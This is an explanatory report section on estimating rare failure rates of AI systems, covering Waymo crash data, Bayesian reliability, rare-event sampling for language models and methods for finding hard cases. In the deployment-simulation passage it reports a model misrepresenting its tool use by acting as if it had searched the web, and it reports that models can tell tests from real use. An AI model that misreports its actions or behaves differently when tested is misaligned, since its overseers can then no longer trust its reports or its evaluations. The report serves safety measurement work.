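Showing an improvement of only 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

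One critic called the estimate of centuries silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before a mass release. A fleet that large can drive those miles only after someone has decided to allow it on the road.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

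Waymo now has such a fleet. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Its figure for the end of March was about 220 million. Its safety data compare the cars' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

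| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance does not plausibly explain these differences. Even three serious crashes are informative, because the 95% upper limit after three events is about 7.8, far below 58. A large improvement also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that had already found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

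Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has varied between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make the minimum distance anywhere from 214 to 272 million miles. A national rate is also a poor comparison for cars that Waymo assesses only on city streets. At about 50 million miles a quarter, driving the 11 billion miles needed to confirm a 20% reduction in deaths would take more than 50 years, though a much larger reduction would be detectable sooner.

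A count of zero crashes is weak evidence of safety when a fleet has driven too few miles. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in either Atlanta or Los Angeles, and lists both as a 100% reduction. It had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would also have had no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, with 67 million miles, the limit is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, so the zero there is good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Less common kinds of crash are also harder to judge. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, and the difference is not statistically significant.

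Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, did an independent analysis using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes to the US government, but without mileage it can compare only the kinds of crash, not how often they happen.

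So Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, but Waymo has now driven enough miles to give a clear result for injuries. However, it drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public. Waymo relies on a safety case, a form of assurance case prepared beforehand, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and doesn't use the crash record for that decision.

### Can earlier evidence replace some of the tests?

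Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it as results come in. But few experts can justify a probability for every possible rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argued that expert judgement will continue to matter and that confidence in it needs formal treatment. In conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of such work, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the rest of the prior is filled in with the assumptions least favourable to the system.

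Suppose the insurer's engineers are 90% sure that the serious-error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 if they are right, and only just above 1 in 10,000 if they are wrong, since a tool that barely misses the target is the hardest to catch. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the tool meets the target is at least

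0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 tests, a little over a quarter of the 30,000.

An obvious objection is that the number of tests needed depends mostly on the engineers' prior confidence. They would need about 32,700 clean tests if they were only 50% sure beforehand, and none if they were 95% sure. If they said 90% when their evidence justified only 50%, 8,300 clean tests would justify only 68% confidence, but the insurer's report would give 95%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software that has to run for a million hours. Someone who is willing to test it for only 1,000 hours must, in effect, believe from the start that it can run that long.

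A strong prior therefore needs strong evidence of its own, and a supplier's record provides only limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a supplier's first ten claims tools all succeeded, the eleventh would have a 92% chance of success, provided it resembled the other ten.

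In aviation, the prior comes from detailed examination of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers who are 95% sure a system has no faults can, after *n* hours without a failure, expect about 10*n* more. They also don't have to cover the aircraft's whole life at once. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and each year without a failure then supports flying the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it ethical as long as the risk is acceptable in every year.

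They do not think the approach transfers easily to AI, because engineers cannot examine how a trained model works as they would a conventional design. It would be absurd to be 95% confident that the insurer's tool has no faults, since it is known to get a fifth of rare claims wrong. A lower prior confidence that it makes no serious errors might be defensible if, for example, separate software stopped it from refusing claims for destroyed homes.

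### What the calculation assumes

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, the grader is correct, the test cases come from the deployment distribution and the system does not change. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that the evidence cannot support even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

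**Independence.** Similar tests provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the insurer's 30,000 claims consist of 3,000 groups of ten near-identical claims, and the tool treats every claim in a group alike, the insurer has in effect run 3,000 tests and can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Failures in the field also cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. Its cars seemed to be improving slightly when the researchers assumed independence, but when they allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

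**A correct grader.** If the person or program checking the answers catches only 80% of serious errors (a sensitivity of 80%), the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8 × *n*), and the insurer would then need 37,500 clean tests. The insurer can make this correction only if it knows the sensitivity, which may be lower on rare claims than on common ones. If the grader misreads the landslip clause in the same way as the tool, it will pass all the resulting errors, and running more tests with that grader will not reveal them.

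**Tests drawn from the deployment distribution.** A change in the mix of claims affects the serious-error rate even more than it affects overall accuracy. Suppose the tool makes a serious error on 1 in 20,000 common claims and 1 in 200 rare ones. The overall rate is normally just under 1 in 10,000, but it rises to about 5.5 in 10,000 in a wet winter when rare types make up 10% of claims. Moving a system to a new customer can have the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to predict one figure from the other.

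A count of clean tests applies only to an unchanged system, so strictly, any correction to the tool resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, with no limit to how much worse. Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many versions of its software, because separate figures for each version would cover too few miles to be informative. The combined figures are good evidence about the cars Waymo has run so far, but weaker evidence about the version it installs next. An insurer that rents its model has even less control, because the supplier may update the model halfway through the 30,000 tests. The insurer therefore needs a rule for when to test again.

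## Can a failure rate too low to observe be estimated?

Researchers can often estimate such a rate to within a factor of ten, and sometimes a factor of three, but the estimate usually applies to an artificial test or a single request, not to everyday use. A run of tests without a failure gives only an upper limit on the rate. To estimate the rate itself, researchers extrapolate from near-failures, or make failures more common and then correct for the increase.

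A failure can be rare because the input is unusual or because the model's output is partly random and the failing output is unlikely. A method that varies only the input or only the random sampling can miss failures that depend on the other.

### Counting failures directly

The simplest method is to run many cases and divide the number of failures by the number of cases. A count of *x* failures varies by chance by about √*x*, so estimating the rate to within about 10% takes about 100 failures. At the insurer's target of one serious error in 10,000 claims, seeing that many failures would take about a million claims, or a whole year's work.

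OpenAI samples on this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A judge model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share showing each kind served as the forecast. After release, the team applied the same judge to real conversations. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it now uses the method in its safety reviews. An insurer could do something similar by running last month's claims through a new version of its tool.

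The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. Had the two matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

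Testing on real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise the test and behave differently. The team had GPT-5.2 produce the replies, then asked the same model, in a separate session, to tell tests from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Direct sampling cannot measure the rate of a failure that does not appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

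### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A request that has never produced a failure may still have some chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each request an elicitation probability, the chance that a single output to that request shows the unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts the highest such probability among many more requests than were tested.

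They convert each probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p* and can take any value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives three possible shapes for the top end of a distribution. The team assumes the one called a Gumbel tail, in which the share of requests scoring above *ψ* follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

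They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* requests should have roughly the score that a share 1/*n* of requests exceed, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

These formulas imply that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. Suppose the insurer finds that the worst claim in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The base-10 logarithm of *p* has halved, from −6 to −3. It should halve again to −1.5 for the worst claim in 10,000, a 3% chance, and to −0.75 for the worst in 100,000, an 18% chance. The insurer would have good reason to expect a serious error even if it had never seen one.

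Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 test requests to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader set of tests, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error in that set was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

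Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which a computer can calculate without generating any text. But a model can word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers to each request and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold if attackers change their approach.

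### Making failures common, then reweighting

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. If *q*(*x*) is the altered model's probability of producing output *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the original model's, the estimate from *k* outputs is

failure rate ≈ (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the outputs that are failures.

Suppose the insurer's supplier alters the tool so that it wrongly refuses a particular claim half the time, giving 500 wrong refusals in 1,000 outputs. If the original tool is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those refusals, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Together they count as 0.1 of a failure, and dividing by 1,000 outputs gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original tool. Sampling the original tool directly would take about 10,000 outputs to find one such refusal.

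In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered model by steering. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for sets of safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference between the two sets to the activations makes unsafe outputs more likely. Very uneven weights make the estimate unreliable, so they then bring the altered model closer to the original, for example by using it only for the first part of each answer.

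One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its single most likely answer, four of the five gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. But when one of those four, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the rates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

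Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one landslip claim could therefore be useless when another customer words the same claim differently.

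Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose nine in ten of the tool's wrong refusals come from misreading an exclusion and the rest from misreading a date. If the altered tool misreads only dates, the estimate will be a tenth of the true rate, and the sample will not reveal the error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They retrain the model to produce the rare event while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In their most easily checked tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including the computation used for training. The models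 were small, and the main gains were for simple events such as the appearance of particular words.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare failures without altering the model. They start many outputs at once, each with an equal weight, and pause them at intervals. At each pause they group the unfinished outputs by how likely each seems to end in failure. They copy outputs in small groups where failure seems likely and drop some from crowded groups, then share each group's total weight among its remaining members. At the end they add up the weights of the failures to get the estimate. It is right on average however they form the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy.

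For one prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the average of 40 runs with the best grouping was within 1% of the true rate, while the average from steering was 35% too high. The typical error of a single run was larger than the rate itself. The method needed about half as many outputs as direct sampling for the same precision. Its outputs, unlike those from steering, also remain useful if the definition of failure widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, most versions of their method stayed within about 2% of the new rate, while the steering estimate was 58% too low.

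### Sampling more of the inputs that fail

Importance sampling can also concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to school maths problems built from templates with varying names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. On one template, the model gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors on problems containing the fraction 2/7.

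The method starts by sampling all values equally. It then gives more probability to values that appear in failures, repeats this ten times, and weights each failure by its original probability divided by its new one. In the best case, this was 156 times as efficient as direct sampling. The other gains were about 17-fold or less, and on one template some models showed almost no gain. The team tested three relatively small models and counted a failure only when the majority of several answers was wrong, which removes many random errors and makes the rest easier to target.

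The reduction in testing depends on how many failures lie outside the clusters. Suppose 80% of the insurer's serious errors come from one kind of claim that makes up 1 in 1,000. Testing those claims more heavily would measure that 80% efficiently, but the other 20% would still be scattered among almost a million claims. Even the best allocation of tests would reduce the number needed by a factor of only about 4.4. The insurer would also need to know the right answer to every claim it generated, which is hard for landslip claims, though easy for maths problems generated from a template.

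### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₘ given *F*ₘ₋₁).

Suppose the insurer wants to know how often its tool underpays a claim by £50,000 or more. It runs 1,000 artificial claims and finds that the worst 100 are underpaid by at least £100. It makes small random changes to those 100 claims to produce 900 more, keeping only changes that leave the underpayment above £100 and accepting them by a rule that preserves the original mix of claims above that level. The worst 100 of this new set of 1,000 are underpaid by at least £1,000. The insurer repeats the process and reaches £10,000. In the last set, where every claim is underpaid by at least £10,000, 200 out of 1,000 are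 underpaid by £50,000 or more. The estimated rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

This takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs of the tool. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, and with only 3,700 it would find no such claim 48% of the time. Even if all the claims were independent, this method's relative error would be about 18% with 3,700 runs, and reducing it to 10% would take about 11,500. The real number of runs needed for 10% is higher because the new claims resemble the ones they came from. The method also needs a measure of how close each output came to failure, so it has no intermediate levels to use if the tool either pays in full or refuses outright.

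*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to models that the team can reach only by sending queries. Their system, RareTrap, turns a list of random numbers into a prompt by choosing 40 tokens (words or parts of words) from the vocabulary of a second, openly available model. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt. The team measured how often such prompts caused extremely long answers and, in open models, also extreme repetition.

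GPT-5.4 produced at least 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts, based on 1,900 queries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 queries. In four comparisons where the rate was high enough to check by direct sampling, the average of five runs agreed with the sampled rate. But replacing the model that supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not measure how often failures happen in real use. Few customers would type 40 tokens chosen in this way, so the results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

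### Amplifying the difference between two versions

When a developer trains a model to stop a particular failure, the difference between the old and new versions shows how to bring the failure back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, define a family of models by adjusting the probability of each next token *u*:

ln *p*_α(*u*) = ln *p*_old(*u*) + α × [ln *p*_old(*u*) − ln *p*_new(*u*)] − ln *Z*,

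where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the new version, 0 gives the old one, and positive values push the model further away from the new version, which should make the failure more common.

The researchers next choose a value α\* at which failures are common but their rate has not begun to level off. They do this by measuring how far the outputs have moved from those of the old version, so nobody has to grade them. They then grade about 1,000 outputs at α\* to find the failure rate *P*\*. They also calculate how quickly the probability of each failing output changes with α. The average over the failures gives the slope *s* of the logarithm of the failure rate. If that logarithm follows a straight line, the rate at any other value β is

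*P*(β) = *P*\* × exp((β − α\*) × *s*).

Suppose the insurer's supplier has retrained the tool to stop it refusing valid claims. At α\* = 4 the retrained tool wrongly refuses a test claim 12% of the time, and the slope is 1.5. The estimated rate is 0.12 × e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 3,400, for the old version and 0.12 × e⁻⁷·⁵, or about 1 in 15,000, for the new one. Small errors in the slope matter when extrapolating this far. If the true slope were 10% steeper, the new version's rate would be less than half the estimate.

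The team tested ALE on short pieces of code in which the failure was a security flaw. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, and the lowest rate was about 1 in 100,000. The tests covered versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B.

The method's estimate was badly off on some tasks, about eight times too low on one and five times too high on another. The team also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling, and this was often more accurate when the amplified model produced the same faulty programs as the real one. On one task the graded sample contained none of those programs, and reweighting gave about 1/75 of the true rate, while ALE's straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. Because an auditor cannot tell in advance which situation applies, Reichherzer and colleagues report the straight-line estimate and use reweighting as a check.

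### How to score the estimates

To compare methods fairly, researchers need events whose true rates they know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a benchmark from Wu and Hilton (2025), who ran three very small language models on random text from eight sources, with about four billion samples from each. They recorded how often each token was the model's top prediction for the next token. The test events have rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At the lowest rate, even four billion samples contain only about four events, so the "true" rate is uncertain.

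Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method. One searches for inputs that trigger the token and reweights them, but for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns zero. The other splits each input's activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning *n* inputs into *n*² artificial ones. This treats the parts as independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

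They scored an estimate *p* of a true rate *q* by the loss

ln(*p*/*q*) + *q*/*p* − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replace this score with

loss = ∫ (*t* − *q*)/(*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*.

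The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α, which is unrelated to the α in ALE, sets how heavily underestimates count relative to overestimates. The two count about equally when α is 1.5. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's.

The choice of α changed which method performed best. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of subset simulation that works on activations, beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. An insurer deciding whether a tool might refuse valid claims from homeless families should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while one deciding which of 50 claim types to investigate first may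 do better with the less biased method.

Averages can also hide the fact that a method is accurate in most runs but wildly wrong in a few. Yang and colleagues therefore report the error, in orders of magnitude, that a method stays within in 95% of runs. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, their method's error by this measure was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

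### What the insurer could use

| Work | Access needed | What varies | Is the answer a rate in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, deployment simulation | Recent conversations and the new model | Inputs and random output | Approximately, for the kinds of conversation sampled |
| Jones and colleagues, extrapolation | Output probabilities, or many repeated queries | Inputs, with a failure probability for each | Only if the test inputs match real ones |
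| Angell and colleagues, steering | The model's internal parameters | Random output | No, it applies to one request |
| Liu and colleagues, weighted ensemble | The model's activations, for the best results | Random output | No, it applies to one request |
| Kim and colleagues, Five-Nines | Queries, and a generator of problems with known answers | Mainly inputs | Only if the generator matches real use |
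| Eshra and colleagues, RareTrap | Queries | Inputs | No, the prompts are artificial |
| Reichherzer and colleagues, ALE | Token probabilities from two versions | Random output | No, the tests used fixed prompts |

An insurer that rents its model can rerun old claims, and it can generate artificial ones if it has a way to grade the answers. Usually, only the supplier can steer the model or compare the token probabilities of two versions.

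The overall failure rate in real use is the average of the failure rates for individual claims, so in principle it can be estimated from them. The supplier could take 1,000 random claims and estimate the failure rate of each from 500 altered outputs. This would work well if the danger were spread over many ordinary claims. But if all the serious errors came from 1 claim in 5,000, there would be an 82% chance that the sample contained no such claim, in which case the estimate would be close to zero however precisely the supplier measured each rate. The insurer would first have to find the dangerous claims.

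## How are rare and hard cases found?

Testers find rare and hard cases by asking experts what could go wrong, sifting records of real use, searching test results for groups with many errors, altering ordinary cases, and running search algorithms in a simulator. These methods find different failures. None of them alone shows how often a failure happens or proves that no other kinds of failure exist.

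### Listing what could go wrong

Engineers often begin with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a system could fail, what would cause each failure, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent or limit the harm. Pan and colleagues adapt this to AI by looking for failures at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which an agent chooses and checks its actions, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. Some failures involve no obviously broken part. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

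A useful list of hard cases is specific. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public set of difficult driving scenes, divides the situations Waymo's cars meet into nine kinds, defined by 24 criteria. The criteria include a cyclist losing control nearby, a uniformed person directing traffic at roadworks and a flooded road. The team also needed a category for scenes picked out individually and another called "Others".

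AI can help draft the list. The system in *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025) asks the user what an agent is for, inspects the agent's code and researches the field before it proposes likely weaknesses. But people and AI systems can list only the hazards they think of. A surveyor would tell the insurer to test landslip claims near old mines, but probably wouldn't think of a claim that fails because the customer's surname is also the name of a town.

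### Sifting records of real use

Xu and colleagues tried their criteria on 6,391,012 miles of driving records. Software selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or roughly 0.03% of the total. If the insurer's records gave similar results, a filter would select about 1,000 of its million claims for staff to read, and about 300 would be worth adding to the test set.

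The 30% is the share of the selected material that was useful. To estimate how much useful material the filter missed, reviewers would have to look at a random sample of what it discarded. A filter based on a list of hazards also tends to miss hazards that are not on the list.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal some rare and hard cases. Pan and colleagues cite a legal case over an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. They use such reports to classify the causes of failures but not to calculate failure rates, because the reports seldom include how many times the system was used. Complaints are also one-sided, since a customer may well complain when an insurer refuses a valid claim but almost certainly won't when it pays an invalid one.

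### Searching for groups with many errors

Slice discovery is the search for coherent groups of cases that a model tends to get wrong, including groups concealed under a single label (hidden stratification). Bissoto and colleagues did a simple version by clustering chest X-rays.

*CASPER* (2026) describes several more elaborate methods. SliceTeller looks for combinations of recorded facts that often occur together, such as "flat roof, storm, reported by phone" for the insurer. This can produce very many groups, so SliceTeller removes redundant ones. Domino works on images and other data that may have no such records. It represents each case as a list of numbers, groups cases by those numbers and the model's errors, and labels each group with the closest match from a collection of phrases.

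Researchers usually test these methods on data that contains a known bad group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten cases that a method ranks as most typical of a group it has discovered, and counts how many belong to the known bad group. Most of the methods it compared were limited to between 2 and 20 groups. An insurer with 50 types of rare claim would need more groups to keep landslip claims separate from others.

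Some groups look bad only by chance. Suppose the insurer has checked 5,000 decisions and found 109 errors, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 claims each. Even if the errors were scattered at random, about five groups would contain five or more of them, an error rate of at least 10%. The insurer should therefore check any suspicious group on fresh claims. *GH-ESD* (2025) suggests also checking whether errors become steadily more common as cases fit the group's description more closely.

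*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce the labelling needed to find more members of a group. A classifier learns from a few labelled examples, and a person then labels only the cases where its predictions are least certain. In experiments on errors in detecting toxic text, this could match the accuracy of training on all the labels.

### Changing what should not matter

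Most tests need a known right answer, and for a landslip claim only an expert may be able to supply one. Metamorphic testing avoids this need by comparing two outputs. The tester changes a detail of the input that should make no difference and checks whether the output changes. If the insurer's tool approves a claim dated "3 May 2026" and refuses the same claim dated "2026-05-03", one decision must be wrong.

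The robustness tests by Rabanser and colleagues also relied on neutral changes, such as replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". Their score is

robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1.

This score measures the overall effect but can miss individual failures. If rewording 100 claims makes five right decisions wrong and five wrong decisions right, accuracy is unchanged and the score is a perfect 1, even though the decisions differ in ten pairs. To find hard cases, the insurer should compare the two decisions in each pair.

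Suppose the insurer rewords all 10,000 rare claims and the tool changes its decision on 600. If the only possible decisions are to approve or refuse, exactly one decision in each of those pairs is wrong, so the insurer has found 600 errors without an expert reading any claims. It will still miss every claim that the tool gets wrong both times. The rewording must also preserve the claim's meaning. For example, rewriting a date as "3/4/2026" could change its meaning, because this is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so a different decision may be justified.

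### Searching a simulator for the likeliest failure

Some failures need a particular sequence of events, and there are too many sequences to try them all. Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to look for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the team, later co-wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026).

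The simulator runs an encounter between two aircraft in short steps. At each step *t* the algorithm chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, which in this case is how the pilots fly when they are not following a warning. If *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, the objective is to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), provided that *s*ₙ is a failure.

A failure here means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The objective includes probability because almost any system will fail if conditions are strange enough. For example, no driver can avoid every car that swerves into their lane at the last moment.

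The algorithm learns from a reward at each step of ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. At the end it receives a bonus if there was a failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. The penalty helps it distinguish a near miss from an uneventful flight. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

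The search repeats the following loop:

1. Restart the encounter from the same position.
2. At each step, either try a new random disturbance or reuse the earlier one with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *V*/*v*). *Q* is the average reward that followed that disturbance, *V* is the number of visits to this point, and *v* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the disturbance here. The second term favours disturbances it has seldom tried, and *c* sets how strongly.
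3. On reaching a point it has never visited, finish the encounter with random disturbances.
4. Update *Q* for each choice along the way, and save the sequence if its total reward is the best so far.

Lee and colleagues ran this loop 2,000 times from each of 100 starting positions and found failures from 18 of them. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. With three aircraft, the search found failures from 25 of 100 positions. In some of these, conflicting messages led all three aircraft to receive the same climb instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

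The team also searched for sequences in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found such failures from 10 of 2,700 starting positions. When they searched for sequences in which only TCAS failed, they found them from 22. An insurer could use the same approach to look for cases that a new version of its tool gets wrong and the old one gets right.

Lee and Kochenderfer also helped test the method on flight management software, which predicts an aircraft's path. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the method found more failures, and more likely ones, than the alternatives they compared it with. But it needs a simulator and a model of which disturbances are likely. To test an agent that discusses claims with customers, the insurer would need a simulated customer and a realistic estimate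 of how likely real customers are to send each message.

### Searching agents' transcripts

An agent's transcript, which records its instructions, reasoning and actions, often shows where the agent went wrong over hundreds of steps, unlike a pass or fail mark. Transcripts have become hard to analyse by hand, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), and much of what researchers know about analysing them is still in blog posts and internal reports. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout now automate part of the analysis. Docent uses language models to find behaviour that the user describes in words.

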